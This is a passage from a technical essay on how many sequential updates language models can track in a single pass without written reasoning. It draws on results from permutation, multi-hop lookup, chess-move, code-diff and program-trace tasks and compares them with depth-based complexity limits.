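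In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had a similar problem with Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting that turns reasoning off. He wrote the beginning of each answer himself and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back. He sees a small chance that the service sometimes hid reasoning, in which case the model's scores below are too high.

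### Swaps, switches and rotations

The oldest results are now out of date. According to *WMIP* (2026), three models from 2022 were near chance on a standard test of tracking swapped objects unless they reasoned in writing. Rezaee and colleagues published in November 2025, but their results are also out of date because their models are from 2023 and 2024.

Each of the three tasks has up to ten updates and ends with a multiple-choice question. In the first, three people in a line change places, and the model has to say whether one is now to the left or right of another. In the second, three people swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing). In the third, five switches turn lights on or off in three rooms. Llama 3 70B did second best, after GPT-4o. The table gives Llama's accuracy, in percent, when the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

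| Updates | People in a line | Swapped objects | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 82 | 100 | 96 |
| 2 | 54 | 58 | 90 |
| 3 | 34 | 38 | 92 |
| 5 | 66 | 32 | 88 |
| 7 | 52 | 32 | 74 |
| Chance | 50 | 33 | 50 |

Each figure is based on 50 questions and has a standard error of up to seven points, which explains much of the unevenness in the first column. Llama 3 70B's replies tended to get somewhat longer as the number of updates increased (a correlation of 0.35), so a few may contain reasoning.

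The model lost track of the swapped objects by the third swap. Its scores look like those of a model that can apply one swap but can't combine two. NC1-hardness doesn't explain the failure, both because the model has 80 layers, more than 25 for each of the three swaps, and because the task involves only three objects, whose permutations form a solvable group.

The lights are easier because each switch overwrites a light's previous state, so only the last press that affects the room matters. Accuracy stayed near 90% up to six presses.

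Rezaee and colleagues also tried the first task with five people, which replaces the solvable group with the non-solvable group S5. Accuracy did not drop. They suspect that with more people, more questions are about two people whose order the swaps left unchanged, so a model can answer from the starting positions. A comparison between three and five people therefore needs questions whose answers the swaps have changed.

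*Ceiling of a Task*, from September 2026, reports a much more demanding test of four Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The task is the A5 word problem expressed in English. Each of the 60 elements is represented by the name of an object's orientation, such as Upright-North. The prompt lists the rotations to apply and shows where each of them takes all 60 orientations. The model can therefore solve the task without outside knowledge by looking up the right entries in the right order.

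The researchers gave each model 200 problems at each length from 4 to 16 rotations. They either made it answer immediately or let it reason and then replaced each token of its reasoning with the same neutral token. Either way, no model got more than 3% of the A5 problems right at any length, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

The two solvable groups with 60 elements, Z60 and A4 × Z5, served as controls, with the same names and prompt. The models did no better on them, scoring at most 4%. They were also at chance on parity, presented as a coin that each step either flips or leaves alone, scoring between 46% and 56% even with four steps. Before the experiment, the researchers expected that removing reasoning would barely lower scores on the solvable groups, and they acknowledge that they were wrong.

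Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B could still do a control task that only required counting marked items, getting 97% right in the shortest texts but only 17% in the longest. The rotation tables were harder. Even with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the same model solved only 62% of the problems with four rotations. Part of the difficulty is therefore in reading the tables, which a model must also do when it answers in a single pass.

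### Chains of lookups

Greenblatt's questions also require dependent steps, but the model has to recall the fact needed at each step. An example of what he calls a two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model first has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt built the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

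The next table gives accuracy in percent, without and with filler where Greenblatt reports both. Filler here means the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 17, with filler 31 | 5, with filler 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 46, with filler 60 | 18, with filler 34 |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but they still fail at very short input lengths.

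To find out how much of this comes from recall, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, as a table of all possible inputs and answers for each hop. The model could then find each result by matching text. When the prompt also repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This model can therefore do four dependent lookups in a single pass, so its failure on four recalled facts must come from recalling them or from using a recalled fact to find the next one.

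Questions that add facts together help separate these two possibilities. With five repeats of the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of questions that asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of one element plus the age at which someone died. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, and accuracy fell to 7.3%. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler, it fell from 89% to 36%. Both models surely know the names of the elements, so if each step had its own small chance of error, the extra lookup would have lowered accuracy by only a few points.

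One possible reason is that a fact may be stored in the weights of an early layer, while the need for it may be computed only in a later layer, when the model can no longer retrieve it. That would be a shortage of depth, but it would appear with only two or three steps and is unrelated to NC1-hardness. It would also explain why tables in the prompt help, since any later layer can read them by attention.

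Extra tokens, whether filler or repeats of the question, add width but no layers. Since filler raises Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%, the model must already have had enough layers to answer the additional questions correctly. Without filler, it lacked either width or the opportunity to use it.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler made no difference to how well two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did on standard questions and mathematics problems, but warns against extrapolating this to larger models. In an earlier post, Greenblatt found that filler and repeating the problem also improve recent models' mathematics when they answer without reasoning. Filler did not fix the Qwen3 models' failures on rotations, so its benefit depends on the model or the task.

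### Sums and executed steps

Predicting the result of a loop that adds up numbers is a basic case of predicting a program's output. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many passes through such a loop a model can carry out in a single answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. It then lists some of the words, and the model has to give the sum of their numbers. Each pass consists of one lookup and one addition.

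None of the larger models managed more than six steps with at least 80% accuracy when they had to answer directly. These models included Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, all from 2024 or 2025. Chance accuracy is close to zero because there are hundreds of possible sums.

Depth is not a convincing explanation here, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and threshold circuits can add any quantity of numbers in constant depth. Sinha and colleagues note that the single-answer task is parallelisable in theory, and they describe their results as observations about current models rather than inherent properties of transformers. The lookups seem to make the task harder. WMIP cites a 2024 study in which the strongest models directly gave the sum of more than ten plain integers, although their accuracy fell as the lists grew.

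In another experiment, the models received one word at a time and stated the running total after each. Every answer needed only one lookup and one addition, however long the series was. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy can therefore fall as the number of updates grows, even when the depth needed for each answer stays the same.

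Six steps is not a general limit for code, because real programs also contain branches and overwritten variables. A variable that is set to a new constant is easier to follow than a running total, and a condition that depends on an earlier result can be harder.

### How errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets 100 steps right 37% of the time. The longest series it can complete with a success rate of at least s is about ln s / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps for p = 99% and s = 50%. Under the same independence assumption, a model that succeeds on 80% of six-step sums has 96.4% accuracy per step. It would succeed on 17% of sums with 48 steps.

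This formula assumes that a mistake is permanent. But if a tracked value has only a few possible states, a second mistake may undo the first. With a 1% chance of error per coin flip, accuracy after 100 flips is about 57%, because only an odd number of errors makes the answer wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ChatGPT. As the number of steps grew, the model more often kept earlier errors and changed correct states that no instruction had touched. It also sometimes returned to the correct state by accident.

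Errors need not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers in the conversation and found that models made more mistakes at step 100 when the history contained more wrong totals. The same experiment tests for lossy attention, where a model finds the relevant part of a long input less reliably. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Lossy attention over inputs of this length therefore affects the smaller models but has little effect on the largest.

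An unfamiliar format can cause failure even when depth is not a constraint. *PermuFormer* (2026) gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 150 problems about permutations of 5, 8 or 11 objects, written in a special notation that an accompanying document explained. The models could write at any length, and Gemini sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens on a question, but all three were only moderately accurate. A verifier that has to answer at once would have to handle the same notation without writing out any steps first.

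Training on verdicts alone may not teach a model to track the updates. In *Ceiling of a Task*, the small networks trained only on the final answer stayed at chance on every group and at every length. This included sums of just eight numbers modulo 60, which networks of the same kind learned when they were given the running total at every position.

### What the shape of the curve shows

A depth limit and compounding errors both make models fail on long inputs, but their accuracy curves differ. Suppose a model has enough layers for six rounds of a scan, which cover 64 random permutations. With 65 permutations it misses one, and a missing random permutation makes every final arrangement equally likely. Accuracy should therefore drop from near 100% to chance almost immediately after 64. With compounding errors, accuracy starts falling at the first update, and doubling the input length squares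 the accuracy. The next table compares the two curves in percent.

| Updates | Scan limited to 64 | Independent steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 92 |
| 16 | 100 | 85 |
| 32 | 100 | 72 |
| 64 | 100 | 53 |
| 128 | chance | 28 |
| 256 | chance | 8 |

A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't rule out a scan. A scan of n updates needs n − 1 combinations to get the final product, and if each one fails 1% of the time, the chance of a correct product also falls gradually as n grows. A sudden drop is more informative, although it can also occur at the longest input length seen in training. Comparing models of the same family with different depths can help distinguish the two explanations, since adding enough layers for one more round should double the length at which a scan fails.

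The published results on pretrained models cover too few lengths to support a firm conclusion, but some of them clearly don't fit independent errors. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two hops came from a constant error rate per hop, it should have scored 46% on three hops and 36% on four. It scored 34% on three and about chance on four.

Opus 4.5's results with tables in the prompt look more like a depth limit, with perfect scores at two and three hops and 75% at four. A constant error rate per hop that gives 75% at four hops would give 81% at three. But three points are not enough to establish a cutoff, and the prompt also gets longer with every table. Chained lookups with a fixed number of hops aren't NC1-hard, so such a limit would reflect how many layers the model uses for each lookup.

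### A test that would isolate the limit

To attribute a failure to NC1-hardness, one would have to change the group while leaving everything else the same. The same model would receive the same prompt with updates from Z60, then from A4 × Z5 and then from A5. All three groups have 60 elements, so the names, the number of table entries and the chance level stay the same. Lengths should start at one update and double until accuracy reaches chance on all three groups. The possible causes predict different results:

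| Cause | Z60 | A4 × Z5 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1-hardness | stays high | stays high | falls at some length |
| Too few layers for a scan | falls, unless the model counts | falls at the same length as A5 | falls |
| Errors that multiply | falls gradually | falls gradually | falls gradually |
| Unfamiliar format | low even at one update | low even at one update | low even at one update |

The important comparison is between A4 × Z5 and A5. The commutative group alone would be a poor control, because a model can solve its problems by counting, without composing elements.

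Scores on A4 × Z5 also need careful interpretation. Small networks in *Ceiling of a Task* scored 25% at length 128 by computing exactly the part of the answer that counting can determine, then guessing among the four remaining possibilities. The same approach scores 1.7% on A5, where counting rules out nothing. Someone who saw only the two scores might attribute the difference to NC1-hardness, although the networks had failed to compose the updates in either group.

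Two additions to the test would help exclude other causes. Padding short series with updates that do nothing would lengthen the text without adding work, so any loss of accuracy would suggest a problem with attention. Running the test on two models from the same family with different numbers of layers would show whether the length at which they fail changes with depth.

*Ceiling of a Task* comes close to this test by giving Qwen3 models all three groups in the same prompt. But its shortest series had four rotations, where the models were already at chance on every group. A comparison between groups is informative only at lengths where the model succeeds on at least one of them, so the researchers would have needed results at one and two rotations, or an easier format. None of the tests described above compared the groups on a model released in 2026.

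A row of balls would be an easier format, since each update would name only two places and need no table. Swaps generate a solvable group with four balls but not with five, so the prompts for the solvable and non-solvable versions would differ by one ball. A commutative version could use only swaps of places 1 and 2 and swaps of places 3 and 4. If accuracy fell at the same length with four balls as with five, NC1-hardness would not be the cause.

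### Observed lengths and what depth allows

Pretrained models fail at far shorter lengths than the constructions allow. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem guarantees that 80 layers, the depth of Llama 3 70B, are enough for 262,144 updates, and that 64 layers, the depth of Qwen3-32B, are enough for 16,384. Even the simplest method, one update per layer, would reach 80 and 64. Llama 3 70B was close to chance on swapped objects after three updates, and Qwen3-32B was at chance on rotations after four, the shortest series in its test.

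These constructions store the effect of every pair of updates in the weights, whereas Qwen3-32B had to find it in the prompt. To merge two rotations before knowing the orientation, it would have had to look up 60 results at once. A more realistic method is to follow the object through four lookups in a row. Depth alone would then explain the model's failure only if each lookup took more than 16 layers.

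That isn't impossible. If a pretrained model composes updates only in the first half of its layers, as some studies of model internals suggest, Qwen3-32B would have 32 layers for the task, and nine layers per lookup would already be too many. But this would be a limit of the method the model learned, not of what 64 layers can do, and it would affect solvable and non-solvable groups equally. Tang and colleagues found that pretrained models gather instructions at the question instead of updating each state along the way, so they are even less likely to have learned an efficient way to compose updates.

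Training matters much more than depth in this range. Eight-layer networks in *Ceiling of a Task*, which were trained only on A5 and given the correct product at every position, tracked about 110 updates with at least 90% accuracy at each position. Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many layers, couldn't track four updates. The figure of 110 updates is more than three times what Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives for eight layers, and it may be close to the most the experiment could show, since the inputs in this comparison had at most 128 updates.

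## How long a game must be

A capacity of 110 updates is large for some documents and small for others, and game records are among the easiest documents to measure. Reading the move list of a chess game and determining whether every move was legal, or what the final board looks like, is a standard example of an NC1-hard task. The hardness proof uses actual chess moves, so we can count how many the hard cases take.

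### Five balls on a chessboard

Merrill and colleagues define the task as computing the final board from a starting board and a list of moves, each written as a source square and a target square. If any move is illegal, the output is a null result. They ignore draws.

To turn the ball problem into this task, they place a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. These five pieces are the balls. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays these moves:

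a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8, a6–a8

After each move in the list, White moves a piece between a1 and b1. One swap therefore takes 12 half-moves, where a half-move is a move by one player. A queen can make any move that a rook can, so the list is legal whatever order the five pieces are in. For the same reason, a verifier can't tell from "a7 to c7" whether the rook or a queen is moving unless it has followed the earlier swaps.

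The final question is whether the rook is back on a8. The queens look alike, so the board shows only where the rook is. That is enough, because every list from Barrington's construction either returns all five balls to their places or moves all five.

### Real games and the longest legal game

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, built a benchmark from games on the chess site Lichess. Their 10,000 test games contain 689,713 half-moves, an average of 69 per game, and their nearly ten million training games average 67. Both sets exclude games with fewer than ten moves by each side. *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (2014) reports that games in a large historical database averaged 75 half-moves in 1970 and grew steadily longer after that.

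A game of 80 half-moves has room for six swaps, and the average Lichess game has room for five. These counts assume that the five pieces are already in place. From the normal starting position, Black first has to promote three pawns to queens, which takes at least 15 of Black's moves, or 30 half-moves. That leaves at most 50 of the 80 half-moves, enough for four swaps.

The 64 updates guaranteed at 32 layers take 768 half-moves when written as chess swaps, about 11 times the length of an average Lichess game. The 262,144 updates guaranteed at 80 layers take 3,145,728 half-moves, and no legal game is that long. Since 2014, a game has ended automatically in a draw once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a pawn move or a capture. Labelle works out the maximum length from this rule in *The longest possible chess game*.

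The players need a pawn move or a capture to end each quiet stretch. Sixteen pawns can make six moves each, which gives 96 pawn moves, and there are 30 pieces to capture. But the pawns can get past each other only if eight of the pawn moves are also captures, which leaves 118 delaying moves. Each allows 75 moves by both sides. The players lose half a move each of the three times they switch who makes the delaying moves, so the longest game has 118 × 75 − 1.5 = 8,848.5 moves, or 17,697 half-moves. According to Futility Closet's *The Longest Game* (2020), Tom Murphy VII presented a legal game of exactly this length, which filled six pages of small type, at a tongue-in-cheek conference.

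Even that game has room for only 1,474 swaps, and the draw rules would stop a long series of swaps much earlier. A swap involves no pawn move or capture, so only 12 swaps fit between one pawn move or capture and the next. A game is also drawn when the same position occurs for the fifth time. Four consecutive swaps that do not involve the rook are enough to cause this, because the queens are interchangeable. The draw rules make the number of possible chess games finite, so NC1-hardness, which concerns inputs of unlimited length, no longer applies.

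The figure of 12 half-moves per swap also depends on the encoding. Black can swap two neighbouring pieces in four moves (a8–a7, b8–a8, a7–b7, b7–b8), or eight half-moves with White's replies. A five-cycle takes four swaps, or 48 half-moves, in the original encoding, but 16 are enough if Black shifts four pieces one square along the row and brings the fifth round to the other end.

A reduction shows that some game records are at least as hard to check as swap lists, but a record with room for six swaps may be harder to check than a list of six swaps. Ordinary games involve up to 32 pieces and don't follow the pattern used in the reduction, so the number of swaps that fit in a record doesn't limit how hard it is to check.

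### Counting every move as an update

A more cautious calculation counts each half-move as one update to the whole board. Eighty updates need seven doublings. At four layers per doubling, the formula gives 33 layers, one more than a 32-layer model has. The next table compares the two ways of counting, using the same formula for both.

| Game | Half-moves | Swaps that fit | Layers for the swaps | Layers if every half-move counts |
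|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Lichess game | 69 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Round figure for a longer game | 80 | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Average game of random legal moves | 328 | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Longest possible game | 17,697 | 1,474 | 49 | 65 |

By either count, an 80-layer model has enough layers for every game the rules allow. But the last column assumes that combining two blocks of chess moves takes no more layers than combining two permutations of five balls, and chess has a much larger state. Each square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, ways to fill the board, which makes a lookup table over whole boards impossible.

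A shorter description of a block of moves lists, for each of the 64 squares, where a piece that stood there ends up, with "captured" as a 65th destination. Liu and colleagues' method for following states through two blocks then needs a width of 65² + 65 = 4,290, compared with 30 for five balls, which still fits into the feedforward network of a large model. Storing the list is harder. With one coordinate per possible destination for each square, it takes 4,160 coordinates, slightly more than the whole vector of OLMo 7B. A binary code reduces this to 448.

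Castling and en passant don't fit this description. A move from e1 to g1 also moves a rook if the piece on e1 is a king, but not if it is a queen. A pawn that captures en passant removes a pawn from a square that the move doesn't name, but a bishop moving between the same two squares does not. The effect of a block can therefore depend on which pieces were there at its start, and combining two blocks may take extra layers. One extra layer in each of seven rounds would raise the requirement for an 80-half-move game from 33 layers to 40.

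Checking legality adds the same number of layers whether the game is short or long. The verifier can run the scan as if every move were legal. The boards before the first illegal move will still be correct, so later layers can find that move by comparing every move, in parallel, with the board before it.

### What the notation gives away

The hardness proof depends on moves being written only as squares. The move *a7–c7* puts whatever was on a7 onto c7, much as x = y in a program copies the value of y, which the reader must already know. This is assignment by reference, the hardest level in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Assignment by value, such as x = 4, is easier. The same paper proves that a single layer of an idealised transformer can find the last such assignment in an input of any length.

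Chess notation can turn the first kind of assignment into the second. A move written as *Qa7–c7* gives the piece as well as both squares. To find what is on c7 at the end of the game, a verifier looks for the last move that started or ended there. If the move ended there, its notation includes the piece, and if it started there, the square is empty. With castling and en passant marked, this works for every square and for a game of any length, so a fixed number of layers is enough in principle, without a scan.

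Standard notation lies between the two. It names the piece and the target square but gives the source square only if the move would otherwise be ambiguous. A verifier can easily see that a knight arrived on f3, but if a later entry is *Nd4*, it has to work out whether that knight or the other one moved. Merrill and colleagues say only that standard notation may make tracking easier. It certainly defeats their construction, because the last move that begins with R gives the rook's position.

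A printed position makes all earlier moves irrelevant to the final board. Suppose a record prints the board after every 16 half-moves. A verifier can check in parallel that each stretch leads to the next printed board. Each stretch needs four doublings, or 21 layers by the formula, even if the whole game has 17,697 half-moves. The required depth therefore depends on the longest gap between printed positions.

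*ChessArena* (2025), a platform on which language models play chess, offers some evidence on how notation affects whether models choose legal moves. Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 68.4% of the time when it saw no move history, 70.2% when the history was written as source and target squares, and 75.4% when it was written in standard notation. Listing the legal moves raised the rate to at least 97% in all three cases, so notation mattered much less than having the legal moves in the prompt.

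On the same platform, 5.5% of moves were illegal with 24 or more pieces on the board, but only 1.6% with 12 or fewer. Positions with fewer pieces come later in a game, so these figures also suggest that the number of moves played is not the main cause of illegal moves.

### Board accuracy by move number

The most informative measurements come from models that Walker and Lyons trained from scratch on the Lichess games. Each half-move was one token that encoded its source and target squares, so the models lacked the help that standard notation gives. After every half-move, a model had to predict 75 labels in one pass, covering the 64 squares, the player to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. A position counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right.

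For a second test, Walker and Lyons generated games of random legal moves and cut them to the lengths of the human games. The next table gives the transformers' accuracy in percent.

| Layers | Positions, human games | Whole games, human | Positions, random games | Whole games, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 0.02 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 92.5 | 53.8 |
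| 6 | 99.96 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 76.6 |

The deeper models were also wider, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth. But six layers were enough to follow nearly every human game to the end, while the guarantee at four layers per doubling requires 33 layers. For a model of the same size (six layers, width 512), Merrill and Sabharwal's A5 fit gives an effective length of only 23 permutations.

A half-move in a real game is evidently much easier to follow than a random even permutation of five objects. One likely reason is that about 69 half-moves are spread over 32 pieces, so the average piece moves only about twice. To tell what is on a square, a model only has to trace back the moves of one piece. Memorised openings explain little of the result. About 17% of the test positions followed a sequence of moves that also occurred in training, but on the rest the six-layer transformer was still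 right 99.95% of the time.

Part of this success depends on how people play, since the six-layer transformer made at least one error in almost a quarter of random games of the same lengths. This error rate is the relevant one for a verifier that must check every move, because a false record may well contain positions that human players rarely reach.

Walker and Lyons also tested the models on the random games at full length. The next table gives the percentage of correct positions in selected stretches of these games for the six-layer transformer and two recurrent models of the same depth and width.

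| Half-moves played | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 100.0 | 99.98 |
| 80–100 | 89.8 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 160–180 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| 240–260 | 72.8 | 88.3 | 13.2 |
| 320–340 | 37.6 | 46.4 | 1.3 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| 500–520 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The transformer collapsed after 300 half-moves, and Gated DeltaNet collapsed even earlier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that the version of Gated DeltaNet used here can in theory follow any finite-state system at every length, so its failure must have a cause other than limited depth. The most obvious one is that the training games were much shorter than the games it failed on. The transformer may have failed for the same reason, even though its collapse looks like a depth limit.

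The strict scoring also exaggerates the collapse. Between half-moves 400 and 420, the transformer still got 96% of the individual labels right, or all but about three of the 75. Some of the errors are probably in the move counters, which reach values that rarely occur in human games. Over all the full-length random games, the transformer had the pieces right in 81% of positions and both counters right in 85%.

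Large pretrained models do much worse, even with the easier notation. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the first 5 to 50 moves of 10,000 Lichess games in standard notation and asked for the resulting board. They scored each predicted board by the share of random four-move sequences legal on it that were also legal on the true board. The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest inputs to 0.015 for the longest. This isn't strictly a single-pass test, because GPT-4o writes the board over many tokens. Harang and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on the prompt.

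Reasoning in writing does not guarantee that a model will reconstruct the board correctly either. Two models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, did so 5% and 1% of the time when playing blindfold on *ChessArena*. A six-layer transformer did far better in a single pass after training on ten million games that included the correct board after every move.

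## How long diffs, program traces and proofs must be

The rules of chess limit how long a game can last, but no similar rule limits the length of a code change, a program run or a proof. Much of the checking in these documents doesn't require state tracking. For example, a reviewer can notice a missing password check without following a series of updates. Before comparing a document with the lengths that 32 or 80 layers can handle, we have to find the part of the check that depends on earlier updates and count those updates in real examples.

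### Line numbers and renames

A diff lists the changes between two versions of a file in blocks called hunks. Each header gives the line where the hunk starts in each version. Adding or removing lines shifts everything below them, so a verifier that checks the headers has to add up the earlier changes.

| Hunk | Old start | Lines removed | Lines added | Shift from earlier hunks | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
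| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 1 | +4 | 54 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 6 | +2 | 92 |

If a diff's first three hunks add a net eight lines, an untouched line 120 right after them becomes line 128. Computing this shift takes a running sum, which is in TC0, so a diff with 10,000 hunks needs no more circuit levels than one with three. The check is easier still because each hunk's header gives its old and new starting lines. Their difference is the total shift from earlier hunks, so a verifier can check each hunk against the one before it.

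A coding agent may instead make its edits one after another, numbering lines as they stand after the previous edit. Whether an insertion shifts a particular line then depends on that line's current position, so a plain sum is no longer enough. But insertions and deletions alone can't reproduce the swapping of balls, because they never change the order of the surviving lines.

The order in which files are renamed can affect which text ends up under which name. Suppose one commit (a saved step in a series of changes) swaps the names of files A and B, and the next swaps B and C. The text that began in A is now in C. If the commits are made in the opposite order, swapping B and C leaves that text in A, and swapping A and B then moves it to B. Both versions of the project contain files named A, B and C, so the list of names doesn't reveal the difference. With five files and a long series of such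 commits, finding where each text ended up is the S5 word problem.

A verifier faces this chain only if it reads the series commit by commit. A diff between the first and last versions shows only the net change, which already combines all the renames. To reach the 64 updates guaranteed at 32 layers, a series would have to exchange names among the same five files 64 times. If each exchange uses a temporary name, that takes 192 renames.

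### The size of real code changes

Ordinary pull requests, the changes that developers submit for review, are much smaller than that. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports 48 added and 7 deleted lines for pull requests written by AI agents, compared with 24 and 8 for those written by people. For single commits, *Agentic Much?* (2026) gives a median of 7 deleted lines with AI assistance and 5 without. AI-assisted commits also add more lines and change more files.

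Studies disagree about whether human or agent pull requests contain more commits. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that human pull requests tend to contain more, with a large effect size. But its totals imply that agent pull requests contain more on average, so the totals are a poor basis for estimating how many commits a typical pull request contains. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind and found that Devin's contained more commits than human ones, while Codex's contained fewer.

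None of these studies counts chains of renames, and the number of changed lines is at best a loose upper bound on the number of dependent updates, because most changed lines don't rename or move anything and many don't depend on one another. If 48 added lines all updated the same state, they would take six doublings and 29 layers at four layers per doubling, so a 32-layer model would have just enough.

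Larger diffs seem to defeat reviewing models. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 short diffs, each with an artificial bug, and 50 real bug fixes with a median length of 117 lines. They scored the reported bugs by F1, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of bugs found. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five.

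| Lines in the diff | Number of diffs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10–50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50–150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 |

Kumar and colleagues call diff size the dominant predictor of the score, but in their data size is confounded with whether the bug was real or artificial. No artificial diff had more than 40 lines, so all 48 diffs above 50 lines were real, while only two of the 102 shorter ones were. The big drop in the score occurs exactly at the size where the artificial diffs end. Among the real fixes, F1 fell only from 0.070 to 0.043, and the second figure is based on 14 diffs.

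The answer key also becomes less accurate as fixes get larger. Kumar and colleagues treated the code each fix changed as the location of the bug, but large fixes often include unrelated tidying that a reviewer has no reason to flag.

A model can also do worse when the diff stays the same but the information around it changes. In *SWE-PRBench*, Deepak Kumar (2026) gave eight models 350 pull requests with different amounts of surrounding information. All eight found more of the issues human reviewers had flagged when the prompt contained the diff and a summary, about 2,000 tokens, than when it contained 2,500 tokens, including details of how the code runs and is tested. The extra 500 tokens added no updates to the change under review, so a limit on state tracking can't explain the loss.

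*SWR-Bench* (2025) reports that review tools struggle to cover complex pull requests fully. It measures complexity by the number of changes the review should have covered, which again isn't the length of a dependent chain.

### Short programs, long runs

To learn what code does, a reviewer may have to work out its trace, the sequence of steps it executes and the values its variables take. Merrill and colleagues show how a few lines of Python can encode S5. A list holds five numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, and each line swaps two entries. Finding where the 1 ends up is the same problem as finding where one ball ends up after the same swaps.

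Written out this way, 64 swaps take 64 lines. A loop removes that connection between the length of the text and the number of updates:

```
x = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
s = 1
for step in range(1000000):
    s = s * 48271 % 2147483647
    i = s % 5
    j = s // 5 % 5
    x[i], x[j] = x[j], x[i]
print(x.index(1))
```

The program has eight lines and roughly 100 tokens. Each pass of the loop computes a new pseudo-random number, uses it to pick two places in the list, and swaps their contents. In about a fifth of the passes, both places are the same and nothing moves. A verifier that predicts the output directly has to follow a million updates, and adding a zero to the loop bound raises that to ten million.

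If the program listed all its swaps, a scan could combine a million of them in 85 layers at four layers per doubling, or in 20 at one layer per doubling. But those figures assume that each swap has its own position in the input, so that the model can process them all in parallel. With 100 tokens and 80 layers, a model computes only 8,000 vectors, so each would have to account for 125 swaps on average. Both the number of positions and the depth therefore limit what the model can check.

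Some long loops are easier to predict. Repeating any permutation of five objects 60 times has no effect, so if the body made the same swaps on every pass, a million passes would give the same result as 40, the remainder when a million is divided by 60. A loop that adds 3 to a total a million times can be replaced by one multiplication. The pseudo-random numbers are there to prevent such shortcuts.

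For programs in general, the impossibility result doesn't depend on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. A fixed-depth model with the same weights at every length runs in polynomial time. By the time hierarchy theorem, predicting what an arbitrary program prints within k steps, with k written in digits, can take exponential time in the length of the input. So no such model can do it at every length, even with a logarithmic number of extra layers. Whether TC0 contains NEXP is still an open question, but it doesn't affect this result because it allows a different circuit for each length.

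Collections of traces for training models give little evidence of how many steps ordinary programs execute. The largest, used to train the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, has traces from more than 120 million functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). The traces record the program's state at events such as an executed line, a return statement or an exception (*CWM*, 2025). A single pass of the loop above therefore produces at least five events.

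Other developers keep their traces short on purpose. For *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a model rewrote program files to print their current state at 15 to 25 points each, with an instruction to keep the whole output to 10,000 to 15,000 characters. These numbers come from the instruction, not from measurements of real software. *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) trained models on generated programs of 5 to 40 lines in a 4,096-token window, and tested longer programs and longer traces separately. Separate tests are right because program length and trace length can differ by any factor.

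So there is no typical figure to compare with 64 or 262,144 updates, but real programs clearly exceed both. A loop over a file with 300,000 rows exceeds the larger number. Reviewers seldom need the exact result of such a run. They can often rely on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. In the example, each pass only exchanges two entries, so the list always contains exactly one 1. A reviewer can establish this for a million passes by reading the loop body once, but still won't know where the 1 is.

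### Proofs that state every line

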